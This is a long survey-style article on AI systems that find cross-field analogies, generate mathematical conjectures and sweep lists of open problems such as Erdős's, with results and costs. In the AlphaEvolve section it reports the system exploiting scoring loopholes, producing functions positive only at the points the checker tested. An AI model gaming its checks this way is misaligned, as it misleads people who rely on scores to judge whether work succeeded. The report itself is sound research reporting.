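Without the extra training, no retriever scored above 26%, and the two that specialise in scientific papers did worse than plain keyword search. Most of the eleven retrievers convert the question and each paper into embeddings separately, then rank the papers by how close their embeddings are to the question's. This is fast because the papers' embeddings can be computed in advance, but the program never processes a paper and the question together.

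The reranker split the 151 papers into eight groups, chose five from each, cut those 40 to ten, and scored the ten one at a time. This took about 20 calls to the model and cost seven cents per question.

Extra training closed most of the gap. Jung and colleagues trained three retrievers on 10,573 other transfers, and their scores rose from 12%, 17% and 25% to 50%, 69% and 70%. The same amount of training on existing search datasets raised them by at most four percentage points. Two of the retrievers also improved on areas they had not been trained on, such as the health sciences. This suggests they had learned something more general than which fields tend to borrow from each other.

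Rewriting the question also helped. A language model wrote eight imaginary passages that might answer it, and adding their words to the BM25 search raised its score from 16% to 44%. For the question on stress and job satisfaction, five of the eight passages mentioned Gaussian graphical models, and the right paper rose from 148th place to first. The language model had already connected the fields when it wrote the passages, so BM25 still only had to match keywords.

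### From 151 papers to the whole literature

Recognising a transfer that someone has already made is easier than finding a new one, and in this test a model might only be recalling the answer. The questions come from papers published by 2025, and the reranker is a 2026 model that may have been trained on some of them. Gentner describes a similar dispute about older models. GPT-3 did well on a set of analogy puzzles, but in a later study both GPT-3 and GPT-4 did much worse than people on similar puzzles that were not in their training data. Current models are far more capable, but the new test doesn't separate recall from reasoning either.

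The test may also leave out the most interesting cases. The wrong answers had to be clearly wrong, so the researchers removed any that a model rated as useful. Some of the removed papers may have contained helpful techniques that nobody had tried.

The test's list is also much shorter than a real database. A paper in the top ten of 151 has outranked about 93% of the candidates, but in a database of 40 million abstracts, roughly the size of the one that SKiM searches, a paper that outranked 93% of the others could still have about 2.6 million ahead of it. The real number would be lower, because the 150 wrong answers look relevant and most of the 40 million papers would not, but the test doesn't measure how much lower. At the test's price per paper, running the reranker on the whole database would cost about $19,000 per question. A practical system needs a retriever to draw up a short list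 first, and the reranker can't rank a paper that the retriever has missed.

### Removing a field's vocabulary

Kulikowski removes field-specific vocabulary by using a language model to rewrite each paper as a description of what it calculates, without naming the field or the method. "PageRank", for example, becomes a random walk on a network, and the description of a paper on drug dosing doesn't mention drugs or patients. An ordinary keyword search then compares the descriptions.

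The test set had 109 papers, which formed 5,812 pairs from different fields, including 210 known matches. Kulikowski scored each method by average precision, which is 1 if every true match ranks above every false one and about 0.04 here for a random order. A keyword search scored 0.222 on the original abstracts and 0.513 on the rewritten descriptions. Adding labels for features such as the type of data raised the score to 0.557, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

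Another experiment tested whether the descriptions capture the calculation. A language model altered ten papers in two ways. When it moved a paper to another field but kept the calculation, the similarity between the old and new descriptions was 0.72, where 1 means identical. When it kept the field but changed the calculation, the similarity was 0.46. For the abstracts, the similarities were 0.50 and 0.55, so their similarity depended at least as much on the field as on the calculation.

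Kulikowski also searched for matches that were not known in advance, which the citation-based test could not do. The program ranked 82,786 pairs from a wider collection of 501 papers. Three language models then judged the 30 highest-ranked new pairs and 30 random ones, without being told which were which. By majority vote, they accepted eight of the new pairs and none of the random ones. That success rate is useful for someone willing to read 30 pairs, but the models were given only abstracts, and some of the matches were between fairly similar topics. The top match paired a paper on tracking spacecraft with one on estimating an object's orientation, and an engineer could probably have found it without help.

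### Asking a language model for an analogy

A researcher can also skip the search and ask a language model to invent an analogy. *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning* (Shen, Druckmann and Zou, 2026) describes a way to do this in two steps. The model first lists the objects and relations in a problem and describes a problem in another field with a similar structure. It then looks for a solution from that field. When asked about locating the source of electrical signals in the brain, the model compared the signals to seismic waves and suggested an algorithm for locating earthquakes.

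Without this kind of prompt, the models' proposals were repetitive. Shen and colleagues used three models to collect 150 proposals for each of 50 biomedical problems. When they simply asked for solutions, the 150 proposals had about as much variety as six completely different ones. Asking for solutions from other fields raised this to about eight, and asking for analogies raised it to about 16.

Four biomedical AI researchers then compared pairs of proposals, one from an analogy and one from the plain request to look in other fields. They judged the analogy-based proposal more novel 78% of the time, but considered only 67% of the analogy-based proposals reasonable, compared with 86% of the others. They also often disagreed about which analogy-based proposals were reasonable (kappa = 0.155), so reading a far-fetched proposal is evidently a poor way to judge it.

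*Sparking Scientific Creativity via LLM-Driven Interdisciplinary Inspiration* (Kargupta, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) describes Idea-Catalyst, a system meant to help at an earlier stage, when a researcher has a problem but no approach. The system splits the problem into questions and searches papers from the researcher's own field to find which questions are still open. It then restates the open questions without jargon and searches distant fields for concepts that might help. For a problem about collaboration between people and AI, it returned psychological research on how partners trade roles during a shared task.

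A language model compared the system's ideas with ideas from published papers on 400 problems. It rated the system's top idea more novel than the published one 83% of the time and more useful 66% of the time. A simpler method that also retrieved papers from both fields scored 68% for novelty and 70% for usefulness, so the more elaborate system gained novelty and perhaps lost a little usefulness. Oddly, the language model often rated an untested idea more useful than one that researchers had chosen to pursue and publish, perhaps partly because of how the ideas were worded.

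Six PhD researchers who tried Idea-Catalyst on problems from their own work were less enthusiastic, rating its ideas 3.22 out of 5 for novelty and 3.00 for usefulness. They rated the questions it had split their problems into higher, at 4.00 for relevance, so it may be more helpful for thinking through a problem than for solving it. Kargupta and colleagues report no human ratings of the simpler method, so it is unclear whether the researchers would have liked it just as much.

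### Whether the borrowed ideas work

All these ratings are of ideas on paper. An idea from a distant field often seems novel just because the reader doesn't know that field, and this has little bearing on whether it will work. Finding that out requires trying the idea, as Kulikowski and Shen and colleagues each did in four cases.

In one of Kulikowski's cases, a free program for a general statistical problem reproduced the output of specialised software for calculating antibiotic doses. This is good evidence that the two fields are solving the same problem. It could save a hospital the cost of the specialised software, but patients would get the same doses as before.

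To get better results, Shen and colleagues selected one promising proposal for each of four biomedical problems and had an AI coding agent build it with little human guidance. For these cases, they used a tool that searches the web because the other models had been referring to sources and software that did not exist.

The first problem was to predict how individual cells respond to a drug. Existing models predicted the average response but missed the variation between cells. Consumers also respond differently to the same economic policy, and this analogy led to a method from economics that treats a population as a mixture of subgroups. Adding the method to an existing model cut the error in the predicted spread of responses from 1.65 to 0.13, while predictions of the average stayed about as accurate. On its own, the method was much worse at predicting the average.

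The second analogy compared signals between cells to radio signals in background noise, and the resulting method beat all 14 published methods on one of two measures. The third compared signals in the brain to traffic in a communication network and led to a method for inferring cause and effect from measurements taken over time. The team used it to study how the two halves of a mouse's brain interact. The new method's results largely agreed with those of the published method and predicted behaviour about equally well. The fourth analogy came from chess programs, which value a piece partly by the square it stands on. The effect of a short sequence within a strand of DNA or RNA also depends on its position. A model based on this idea set new records on two of the six datasets tested.

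Most of these are real improvements on public benchmarks. They show that a borrowed idea can work, but not how often, because the team built only one promising proposal for each problem. It is also unclear how much the analogies contributed, because Shen and colleagues compared their results with published methods but not with ideas the same models would have produced without an analogy. Mixture models and signal-to-noise ratios are standard tools, and a model might have suggested them if simply asked for a better method. A fairer test would randomly pick proposals from prompts with and without analogies, build them all and count how many work. Generating the proposals costs about two cents per problem, so nearly all the expense would be in building and testing them.

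## Programs that propose conjectures

Mathematicians also have more untested ideas than they can use. A conjecture is a statement that seems true but that nobody has proved, and a computer can produce enormous numbers of them. Davila describes a program from the late 1950s by the logician Hao Wang that generated a huge number of formulas in elementary logic. The challenge was to find the few that a mathematician would care about, and designers of such programs have worked on it ever since.

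Much of this work concerns graphs, which are networks of points (vertices) joined by lines (edges). A program starts with a store of example graphs and calculates many quantities for each one, such as the number of vertices. It then tests relations between the quantities, usually inequalities, and discards any that fail for a stored graph, are trivial, or follow from ones it already has. Mathematicians try to prove or refute the rest, and any counterexample they find goes into the store.

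### Graffiti's filter on four small graphs

Siemion Fajtlowicz, a mathematician at the University of Houston, wrote the best-known early program, Graffiti, in the 1980s. *Conjecture of TxGraffiti* (2021) calls it the first program whose conjectures led to published research. According to *Adaptive Monte Carlo Search for Conjecture Refutation in Graph Theory* (2023), Graffiti tried inequalities of forms such as I ≤ J, I ≤ J + K and I + J ≤ K + L, where each letter stands for a numerical property of a graph or the number 1. With 60 properties, the last form alone gives more than three million inequalities. Many of those that hold for every stored graph follow from simpler ones.

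Fajtlowicz's solution was a filter he called the Dalmatian heuristic. It keeps a new inequality only if, for at least one stored graph, it gives a tighter bound than all the earlier ones. In the version that *Advancements in Research Mathematics through AI* (2023) describes, the new bound must also be exact for that graph.

Suppose the program is looking for upper limits on the *independence number* α, the largest number of vertices with no edges between them. For each graph, it also has the number of vertices n, the *matching number* μ (the largest number of edges that share no vertices) and the *minimum degree* δ (the smallest number of edges at any vertex). It stores four graphs, all from a worked example of Davila's, with values that are easy to check by hand. One of them, the double star, has two connected hubs, each with two more vertices attached.

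| Graph | n | α | n − μ | n − δ | n − 1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Path of three vertices | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Triangle | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Four vertices, all connected | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Double star | 6 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The program first tries α ≤ n − μ, which holds for all four graphs, and keeps it. It then tries α ≤ n − δ. This bound is looser for the double star, but for the triangle it gives 1 where the first bound gave 2, so the program keeps it too. The third candidate, α ≤ n − 1, also holds for all four graphs, but it is not tighter than both earlier bounds for any of them, so the program discards it.

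The two surviving bounds now give the exact value of α for every graph in the store, so no further upper bound can pass the filter until someone adds a graph for which both bounds are too high. One such graph is two triangles joined by an edge, where α is 2 but the bounds give 3 and 4.

Both surviving conjectures are true for all graphs. An independent set can include at most one end of each edge in a matching, so it leaves out at least μ vertices. It also leaves out every neighbour of any vertex it includes, and each vertex has at least δ neighbours. But passing the test on four graphs did not guarantee this. If the program had started with α ≤ 2μ, it would have kept that conjecture too, because the inequality holds for all four graphs. The inequality fails for a star with three outer vertices, where α is 3 and μ is 1.

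Leading mathematicians proved some of Graffiti's conjectures. Paul Erdős, Michael Saks and Vera Sós proved that a connected graph's radius is at most its independence number. The radius is the distance from the most central vertex to the vertex farthest from it. Fan Chung proved a similar limit on the average distance between vertices. Odile Favaron, Maryvonne Mahéo and Jean-François Saclé proved a lower limit on the independence number that depends only on how many edges each vertex has.

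### TxGraffiti

Davila's TxGraffiti, the descendant of Graffiti that supplied the example, uses optimisation to choose the numbers in an inequality. To bound α from above using another quantity x, it looks for the line mx + b that lies on or above the data for every stored graph, with the smallest total gap between the line and the data. It repeats this for each quantity and each type of graph, ranks the resulting inequalities by the number of graphs for which they are exact, and applies a version of the Dalmatian filter.

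Looking at one type of graph at a time can reveal relations that hold for that type but not for all graphs. For instance, the inequality α ≤ μ fails for the path, where α is 2 and μ is 1, but holds for the triangle and for the graph with four connected vertices. The latter two graphs are *regular*, meaning that every vertex has the same number of edges. TxGraffiti proposed that α ≤ μ for all regular graphs with at least one edge, and mathematicians proved it.

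One proof takes only a few lines. If each vertex has r edges, then any k members of an independent set have rk edges in total. No vertex has more than r of these edges, so the k members have at least k neighbours. By Hall's marriage theorem, each member can then be paired with a different neighbour, and these pairs form a matching. The inequality is useful in practice because α is generally very slow to calculate for a large graph, while a computer can find μ quickly.

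Davila lists several more conjectures that became published theorems, and says that well-known examples quickly refuted others. Another conjecture concerns a game in which some vertices start out blue, and a blue vertex with exactly one uncoloured neighbour turns that neighbour blue. The *zero forcing number* is the smallest number of starting vertices that can turn the whole graph blue. TxGraffiti proposed that this number is at most α + 1 for connected graphs with no more than three edges at any vertex, except the graph of four vertices that are all joined to each other. Mathematicians have proved this for some types of graph, but the general case is open. Davila reports a selection of successes and doesn't count everything the program produced, so its success rate is unknown.

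### The Ramanujan Machine

The same approach works for numbers such as π and e. Raayoni, Gottlieb and colleagues (2019), in *The Ramanujan Machine*, searched for formulas for these constants with a program named after Srinivasa Ramanujan, an Indian mathematician who wrote down many formulas without proofs. *Nature* published the work in 2021. The formulas are continued fractions, in which each fraction contains the next, as in this one that the program found:

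e / (e − 2) = 4 − 1 / (5 − 2 / (6 − 3 / (7 − …)))

The left side is about 3.7844. Stopping after one, two and three fractions on the right gives 3.8, 3.7857 and 3.7845.

To find such matches, the program calculates a long list of continued fractions to about ten digits and stores the results. It then calculates a list of simple expressions containing e and looks up each value in the stored results. With a million entries on each list, this takes about two million calculations instead of a trillion pairwise comparisons. The program recalculates any matches to more digits to weed out coincidences, and the team checked formulas to as many as 2,000 digits. They estimate that the chance of a random match to more than 50 digits among a billion candidates is below 10⁻⁴⁰, so such a match is very good evidence for a formula, though not a proof.

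Some of the formulas were already well known, including one for 4/π. Readers proved all the formulas in the paper's first version within a few months of its release. The team then extended the search and found more, some of which were still unproved when the 2020 version appeared.

Quick proofs suggest that many of the formulas were close to existing theory, so one more formula for e may not be worth much, but a large collection can be more valuable. *Algorithm-assisted discovery of an intrinsic order among mathematical constants* (2023) started from hundreds of the program's formulas for e and generalised them into a single structure, a grid in which each step multiplies by a matrix and every route between the same two points gives the same product. Different routes across the grid produce different formulas, so formulas that had looked like separate coincidences had a common explanation.

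### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve looks for examples instead of general statements. Many open problems are about how large or small something can be, and an example that beats the record proves that the record was not the limit.

The user supplies a program that scores candidates. A language model writes variations on existing search programs, and each variation gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to find the best example it can. The model then writes new variations on the programs with the best scores. One slow call to the language model can therefore start a search through millions of candidates with little compute.

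*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that the original AlphaEvolve experiments covered 54 sizes of matrix multiplication, a basic operation in computing. AlphaEvolve matched the best known method for 38 and improved on it for 14. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues then tried it on 67 problems from several areas of mathematics (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025). It rediscovered the best known answer in most cases and improved on it in several. Setting up a problem usually took no more than a few hours.

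AlphaEvolve did much better when an expert in the problem wrote the instructions. It also exploited loopholes in the scoring. For example, if a function had to be positive everywhere but the scoring program checked only certain points, the search might find one that was positive only at those points. Georgiev and colleagues concluded that AlphaEvolve was good at finding combinations of standard ideas that nobody had had time to try, but was probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

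AlphaEvolve's results on Ramsey numbers show that a new record can be a small advance. R(r, s) is the smallest number of guests at a party that guarantees either r who all know one another or s who are all strangers. To prove that R(4, 20) is at least 237, one need only describe a party of 236 with neither group. Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta (2026), in *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures*, used AlphaEvolve to raise the lower limits on nine Ramsey numbers, including R(4, 20), from 234 to 237. Five months later, *Ramsey number R(4, 20) ≥ 252* (2026) raised that limit by another 15. In October, *Lower bounds for Ramsey numbers* (2026) used an AI coding agent to raise the lower limit for R(8, 10) from 343 to 345. The best upper limit for R(8, 10) is 4,402, so its true value is almost as uncertain as before.

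AlphaEvolve can also produce something closer to a conjecture. In one experiment, Georgiev and colleagues scored its programs on many prime numbers at once, which rewarded constructions that might work for infinitely many. The problem was to find small *Kakeya sets*, which contain a line in every direction, in a finite space with p points along each side. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a construction with at most

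p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points when p is a prime that leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 4. For p = 5, that is 53 of the 125 points. A second AI system, Deep Think, proved the formula, and a third, AlphaProof, turned the proof into a form that the proof-checking program Lean could verify. The improvement over the previous record was small, but AI had gone from a pattern to a verified theorem. In four dimensions the proof was too difficult for AlphaProof, and the researchers had to check it by hand.

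### Language models that propose conjectures

Language models can also suggest conjectures that would not appear in any table of quantities. The system in *MECA* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) develops a conjecture together with part of an argument for or against it. One group of agents suggests arguments and revises the conjecture to fit them, while another looks for errors and rejects conjectures that are trivial or already settled. The aim is a precise conjecture with a known gap in its proof.

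Long and colleagues used MECA to produce 100 conjectures and gave an automated prover five hours on each, without the partial arguments. The prover proved 35, refuted 11 and left 54 unresolved. The researchers judged that ten of the unresolved conjectures had a flaw, such as a missing assumption, and that the other 44 were only difficult. MECA therefore did well at writing clear statements. The results are weaker evidence of the conjectures' value, since one settled in five hours might be a routine exercise and one left unresolved might be difficult but dull.

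*PatternMiner* (Zeng, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) combines a language model with the older approach of learning from examples. Its agent generates data about a problem, trains a small model to predict some property, and examines which features the small model relies on. The agent turns these features into a conjecture, searches for counterexamples and revises the conjecture. In one case the small model relied on the largest of several numbers, which led the agent to an already known condition. The agent then tried to extend the condition to the two largest numbers, but a counterexample refuted the extension.

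Zeng and colleagues ran the system on five problems from a well-known list by the mathematician Richard Stanley and obtained new theorems related to four of them, though they did not solve the problems themselves. OpenAI soon overtook one result by settling the whole conjecture. Another result needed human help. The agent found examples that defeated a certain test in five, six and then seven dimensions, and went on looking for bigger ones instead of generalising from them. The researchers told it to look for a construction that would work in any number of dimensions, and that became the theorem.

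### Which conjectures are worth proving

An inequality can be true and new but still worthless. In *AutoGraphForge*, Pastorek (2026) warns of an "avalanche of triviality" and shows how hard it is to prevent. His system, which builds on TxGraffiti, tests each conjecture on 348,207 graphs and compares it with 559 known relations. In one early run, it produced 3,959 candidates and refuted 1,249. Graphs from prepared collections and random graphs accounted for 1,243 of the refutations. Specialised algorithms for finding counterexamples, which Pastorek had not tuned, accounted for the other six.

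A larger run left 6,522 conjectures. Pastorek examined the 100 that were exact for the most graphs. Forty-nine were rediscoveries, two followed from stronger conjectures on the list, and one had a pointless condition. He did not know the other 48 to be trivial or false, but that is only weak evidence of their value. He proved two conjectures from the full list by combining classical results, and says that neither is a deep theorem.

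The choice of conjectures matters more as proofs get cheaper. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) tested three language models on 492 open conjectures about sequences of whole numbers, with a budget of $50 per attempt. The best model settled 147. Adamczewski thinks most of the conjectures had received little attention, so settling them may not matter much to anyone.

In *What makes a theorem interesting?*, Gangloff (2026) used Mathlib, a large library of theorems with proofs checked by Lean, to try to measure what mathematicians value. Gangloff treated a theorem as interesting if contributors had marked it as a main result, if it appeared on a list of notable theorems, or if the notes gave it a name. Gangloff tried to predict each of these signs separately and scored each method by how often it ranked an interesting theorem above another from the same subfield, where guessing would score 50%.

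| Method | Score across the three signs |
|---|---:|
| Best single feature | 71–73% |
| All features of the theorem and its proof | 78–83% |
| Language model, given only the statement | 76–81% |
| Features and language model together | 81–87% |

Interest is therefore partly predictable, and the same features mattered across most of mathematics. But many of these features describe the proof, such as its length and how many subfields it draws on, and a conjecture doesn't have a proof yet. The comparison was also between theorems that people had already considered worth adding to a library. A method that does well on Mathlib could still leave a mathematician with a long list of dull results after sorting through 6,522 raw inequalities.

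### Conjectures and dual use

A conjecture can give attackers and defenders a new target, or suggest that a problem has structure nobody had noticed. The theorem about regular graphs is a harmless example: it gives a bound that is fast to calculate for a quantity that is slow to calculate. Public-key cryptography depends on certain calculations remaining slow, so an unexpected shortcut for one of them could threaten its security. Filters that select tight or elegant statements would not flag such a shortcut as dangerous, because they don't assess how a result could be used.

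Even then, the conjecture would do no damage by itself, and in Bostrom's terms it would be an idea hazard at most. Someone would first have to prove it, or at least establish that it holds in the cases that matter, and then turn it into a working method. The time this takes gives people a chance to review a worrying conjecture before anyone can use it, but the first step can now be short. The prover that tested MECA's conjectures settled 46 of them in no more than five hours each, and PatternMiner can try to prove a conjecture in the same run that produces it. AlphaEvolve's output can be a working program, which may leave nothing to prove.

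## Running AI systems over lists of open problems

AI systems can work on problems people have already posed instead of inventing their own conjectures. Mathematicians have published tens of thousands of questions they could not answer, and many have received little attention since. In November 2026, the website Left to Solve listed 57,410 of them and invited anyone with an AI agent to try one. A problem sweep runs an AI system over a whole list like this.

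### The steps of a sweep

The easiest way to assemble a list of open problems is to reuse an existing collection. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a set of open problems prepared for AI systems and drawn from published lists, Wikipedia and questions on MathOverflow, a website where mathematicians ask each other for help. Extracting questions from research papers with a language model, as Zámečník and colleagues did, also finds questions that nobody has listed, but the model can misread a question or choose one that a later paper answered.

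The system then attempts each problem, usually several times. Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia writes a proof in ordinary mathematical prose, checks it for mistakes and revises it. AutoMath, a free program its developer presents in *An automated proof that R(B_8,B_10)=37* (2026), keeps a queue of problems and saves its notes on each attempt so it or its user can return to them. It also searches for open problems itself, so the user doesn't need to supply a list.

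Language models write many wrong proofs that look right, so the next step is to filter them. A second model can check proofs in any area of mathematics for gaps, but it may overlook the same mistakes as the first. A proof checker doesn't overlook gaps, but it only accepts proofs written in its own formal language, and translating a long proof into that language can take a lot of work.

A correct proof may not be new, so someone has to search the literature for earlier solutions. Experts then read the remaining proofs and decide whether each one answers the question the original author meant to ask. The filters save these experts much time, but may also reject correct proofs, which nobody then reads.

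### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language in which people write mathematical statements and proofs so precisely that a computer can check every step. For example, to state that the sum of two even numbers is even, the user first has to define "even". The definition could be that a number n is even if there is a whole number k with n = k + k. To prove the statement, the user starts with two even numbers, k + k and m + m, and has to give a whole number that, added to itself, equals their sum. That number is k + m, because (k + k) + (m + m) = (k + m) + (k + m). Lean also requires the user to justify this equation, a step that a textbook would leave out.

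A small program called the kernel checks each step of a proof and accepts it only if it follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. Who wrote the proof, and how, makes no difference. An AI system can therefore guess thousands of times and keep whatever the kernel accepts, and a reader who trusts the kernel doesn't need to trust the AI.

The kernel checks the statement exactly as someone wrote it, which may not be what they meant. For example, Lean's subtraction on natural numbers gives 3 − 5 = 0. Anyone who forgets this when translating a conjecture may write a formal statement that is much easier to prove than the real problem, and an AI system that tries every route to a proof is quite likely to find the easy one. *Formal Conjectures* reduces this risk by including simpler, already solved versions of a problem. If one of these turns out to be false in Lean,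 the definitions probably contain an error.

*From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) adds that a theorem accepted by the kernel is not necessarily new or important. In January 2026, for example, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solved several problems posed by Paul Erdős, and another AI system, Aristotle, translated the proofs into Lean, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). One of the problems listed as open, number 397, turned out to be a question from the 2012 test that selected China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students.

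### Old answers to Erdős's problems

Erdős, who died in 1996, wrote more than 1,500 papers and posed open problems in them and in many other places. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, collects the problems on a website that gives each one its own page and marks it as open or solved. At the end of October 2025, the site listed 1,105 problems, 685 of them open. The problems are popular for testing AI because they are short, numerous and varied in difficulty, and some are famous.

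In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced on social media that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. The solutions were real, but GPT-5 had found them in published papers. Bloom explained that his website listed a problem as "open" if he did not know of a solution. Weil deleted the post. When OpenAI announced an original proof in May 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* still mentioned the backlash against his claim.

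*Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) has a more careful account in a chapter by the mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke. GPT-5 found published solutions to ten problems that the website had not marked as solved, and substantial partial results on ten others. Sawhney and Sellke say mathematicians had wasted a fair amount of effort on problems whose answers were already known.

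Embarrassment about the announcement has somewhat obscured the value of the search. Finding a published proof settles a problem as firmly as writing a new one, and saves other people from working on it. An overlooked proof is also a pure example of Swanson's undiscovered public knowledge. A keyword search can easily miss it, because a paper can prove the required theorem without mentioning Erdős.

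### From 700 problems to five new solutions

*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, January 2026) reports that Google DeepMind ran Aletheia on 700 Erdős problems that Bloom's website listed as open. A model checked the attempts, and mathematicians graded those that passed.

| Stage | Number left |
|---|---:|
| Problems listed as open | 700 |
| Answers that the AI verifier passed | 212 |
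| Answers clear enough for experts to grade | 200 |
| Technically correct answers | 63 |
| Correct answers to the question Erdős intended | 13 |
| Apparently new solutions | 5 |

The AI verifier was useful but unreliable. It saved the experts from grading almost 500 answers, but of the 200 they did grade, 137 were wrong. Another 50 were correct but relied on a reading of the problem that Erdős had not intended. Lean would have removed the 137 wrong proofs but not necessarily the other 50, since a formal statement can contain the same misreading.

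Eight of the 13 meaningful answers were to problems already solved in print. Checking for earlier solutions was the hardest part of the study. After publication, the team reclassified its answer to problem 935 as an independent rediscovery, which reduced the number of new solutions to five. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* later put the number at four. Feng and colleagues also warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces a proof from its training data without any sign that it is doing so. They conclude that the problems they settled had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult.

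Jiang and colleagues warn against treating 13 out of 700 as a success rate. Most of the 13 problems had already been solved, and experts read only the output that the verifier had passed. A different selection of problems could have given a very different figure.

Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), tried to remove the effect of obscurity. From the 652 problems still open in August 2026, Bloom chose 68 that he considered interesting and difficult. Five AI models attempted them with a budget of up to $300 per problem, and only a proof or disproof in Lean counted. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 (3%). In an earlier sweep that the paper cites, an agent that searches for Lean proofs settled nine of 353 Erdős problems. The two lists were very different, so the scores don't show which system was better, but it seems clear that until the summer of 2026 AI systems still could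 not solve most of the hard Erdős problems.

### OpenAI's release of October 2026

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published a much larger set of results from an unreleased model. *OpenAI一次性公开377项AI数学成果* (杨, 2026), a report for the Chinese news site DoNews, counts 377 results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 722 papers on 372 problems. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so it produced results on roughly one in eleven.

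Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI listed 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. About 42% came with a complete Lean proof. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues regard as normal for research at this level.

*OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, its most powerful subscription service. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost of that computing at $100 to $1,000. If the failed attempts cost about the same, OpenAI spent between $1,000 and $11,000 for each problem on which it had something to publish, far less than the salary of a mathematician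 who works on a problem for a year.

The most celebrated result was an exception to this procedure and probably took much more computing. It concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Except for some well-understood ones, the zeros all lie in a vertical strip of the complex plane, between the horizontal coordinates 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis is that they are all on the line at 1/2. Mathematicians had previously ruled out zeros only in a sliver along each edge of the strip, which gets thinner higher up. The model proved that there are no zeros to the right of 7/8 and, by symmetry, none in the strip to the left of 1/8. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) quotes a mathematician who thought that a human would have won a Fields Medal for it at once. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal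 Claude models, proved the full hypothesis.

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, knew of no direct practical use for any of the results, but in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) he expects some to follow if the relevant experts come to understand the ideas in all 372 papers. That could take a long time, because a sweep can evidently produce proofs much faster than anyone can absorb them. OpenAI has acknowledged this problem. On October 26 it released three more results, including a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and this time it asked outside experts to organise groups to study each result. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the manuscripts as "a form of raw research data".

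### How many important problems have fallen

A count of solved problems is of little use if most of them were obscure, as the early Erdős sweeps showed. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, therefore ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and checked which had been resolved. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. That earlier period averaged less than one a year, with at most four in any year, so the recent rate is more than 60 times as high.

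One advantage of ranking problems by how often papers mention them is that mathematicians wrote those papers before anyone knew which problems AI would solve. But mentions measure fame, which only partly reflects importance. A problem with a memorable name is easy to count and popular in the introductions of papers, while a technical question that matters a great deal to a small field may have no agreed name.

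Another ranking also suggests that some of the problems AI has apparently solved are ones people cared about. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) had language models compare pairs of problems for importance, and combined their judgements into a list. The models considered a problem's fame, how central it is to its field, and how far a solution would reach beyond that field. According to Leech and colleagues, the October 6 release includes apparent proofs for 90 of the 500. The models' judgements presumably owe much to the same papers that djbinder counted, so the two lists are not fully independent.

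Counterexamples were a minority of the AI results in both sets of results, even though a computer can try out a vast number of cases. Among djbinder's top 300 problems, they made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results over the previous decade. In OpenAI's release, they made up 21%, or 78 of the 372 problems.

### The unit distance problem

These counts do not show whether the solutions came from matching problems with techniques from other fields, as in the searches for analogies, or from inventing new techniques. The best-known example of a match is the unit distance problem, which a general-purpose OpenAI model solved in May 2026. OpenAI was testing the model on a collection of Erdős problems that included this one.

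In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid with points one unit apart has about 2n such pairs, because each point has four neighbours and each pair includes two points. Erdős got more out of the same grid by picking a longer distance. Since 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², a point far from the edge has 16 others at a distance of √65. If the whole grid shrinks until √65 becomes one unit, there are about 8n pairs. Bigger grids allow numbers that are sums of two squares in more ways, and the number of pairs grows like

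n^(1 + c / log log n)

for some constant c. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n increases, though extremely slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better, so that for any fixed ε above zero, the number of pairs would be less than n^(1 + ε) once n was large enough.

The model proved him wrong by finding arrangements, for infinitely many values of n, with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The Decoder reports an estimate by Will Sawin of Princeton University that the gain is about 1% each time the number of points doubles. At that rate, the gain reaches a factor of two after about 70 doublings, or 10²¹ times as many points. The exact answer is still unknown, since the best upper limit, from 1984, grows like n^(4/3).

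The improvement came from algebraic number theory, which studies number systems that extend the whole numbers. The simplest such system is the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. These numbers correspond to the points of the square grid. The number 65 equals both (1 + 8i)(1 − 8i) and (4 + 7i)(4 − 7i), which is another way of writing its two sums of squares. The new construction takes points from much larger number systems, which contain more numbers that can serve as steps of length one, and projects those points onto the plane. A 1964 theorem by Golod and Shafarevich guarantees that infinitely many suitable systems exist.

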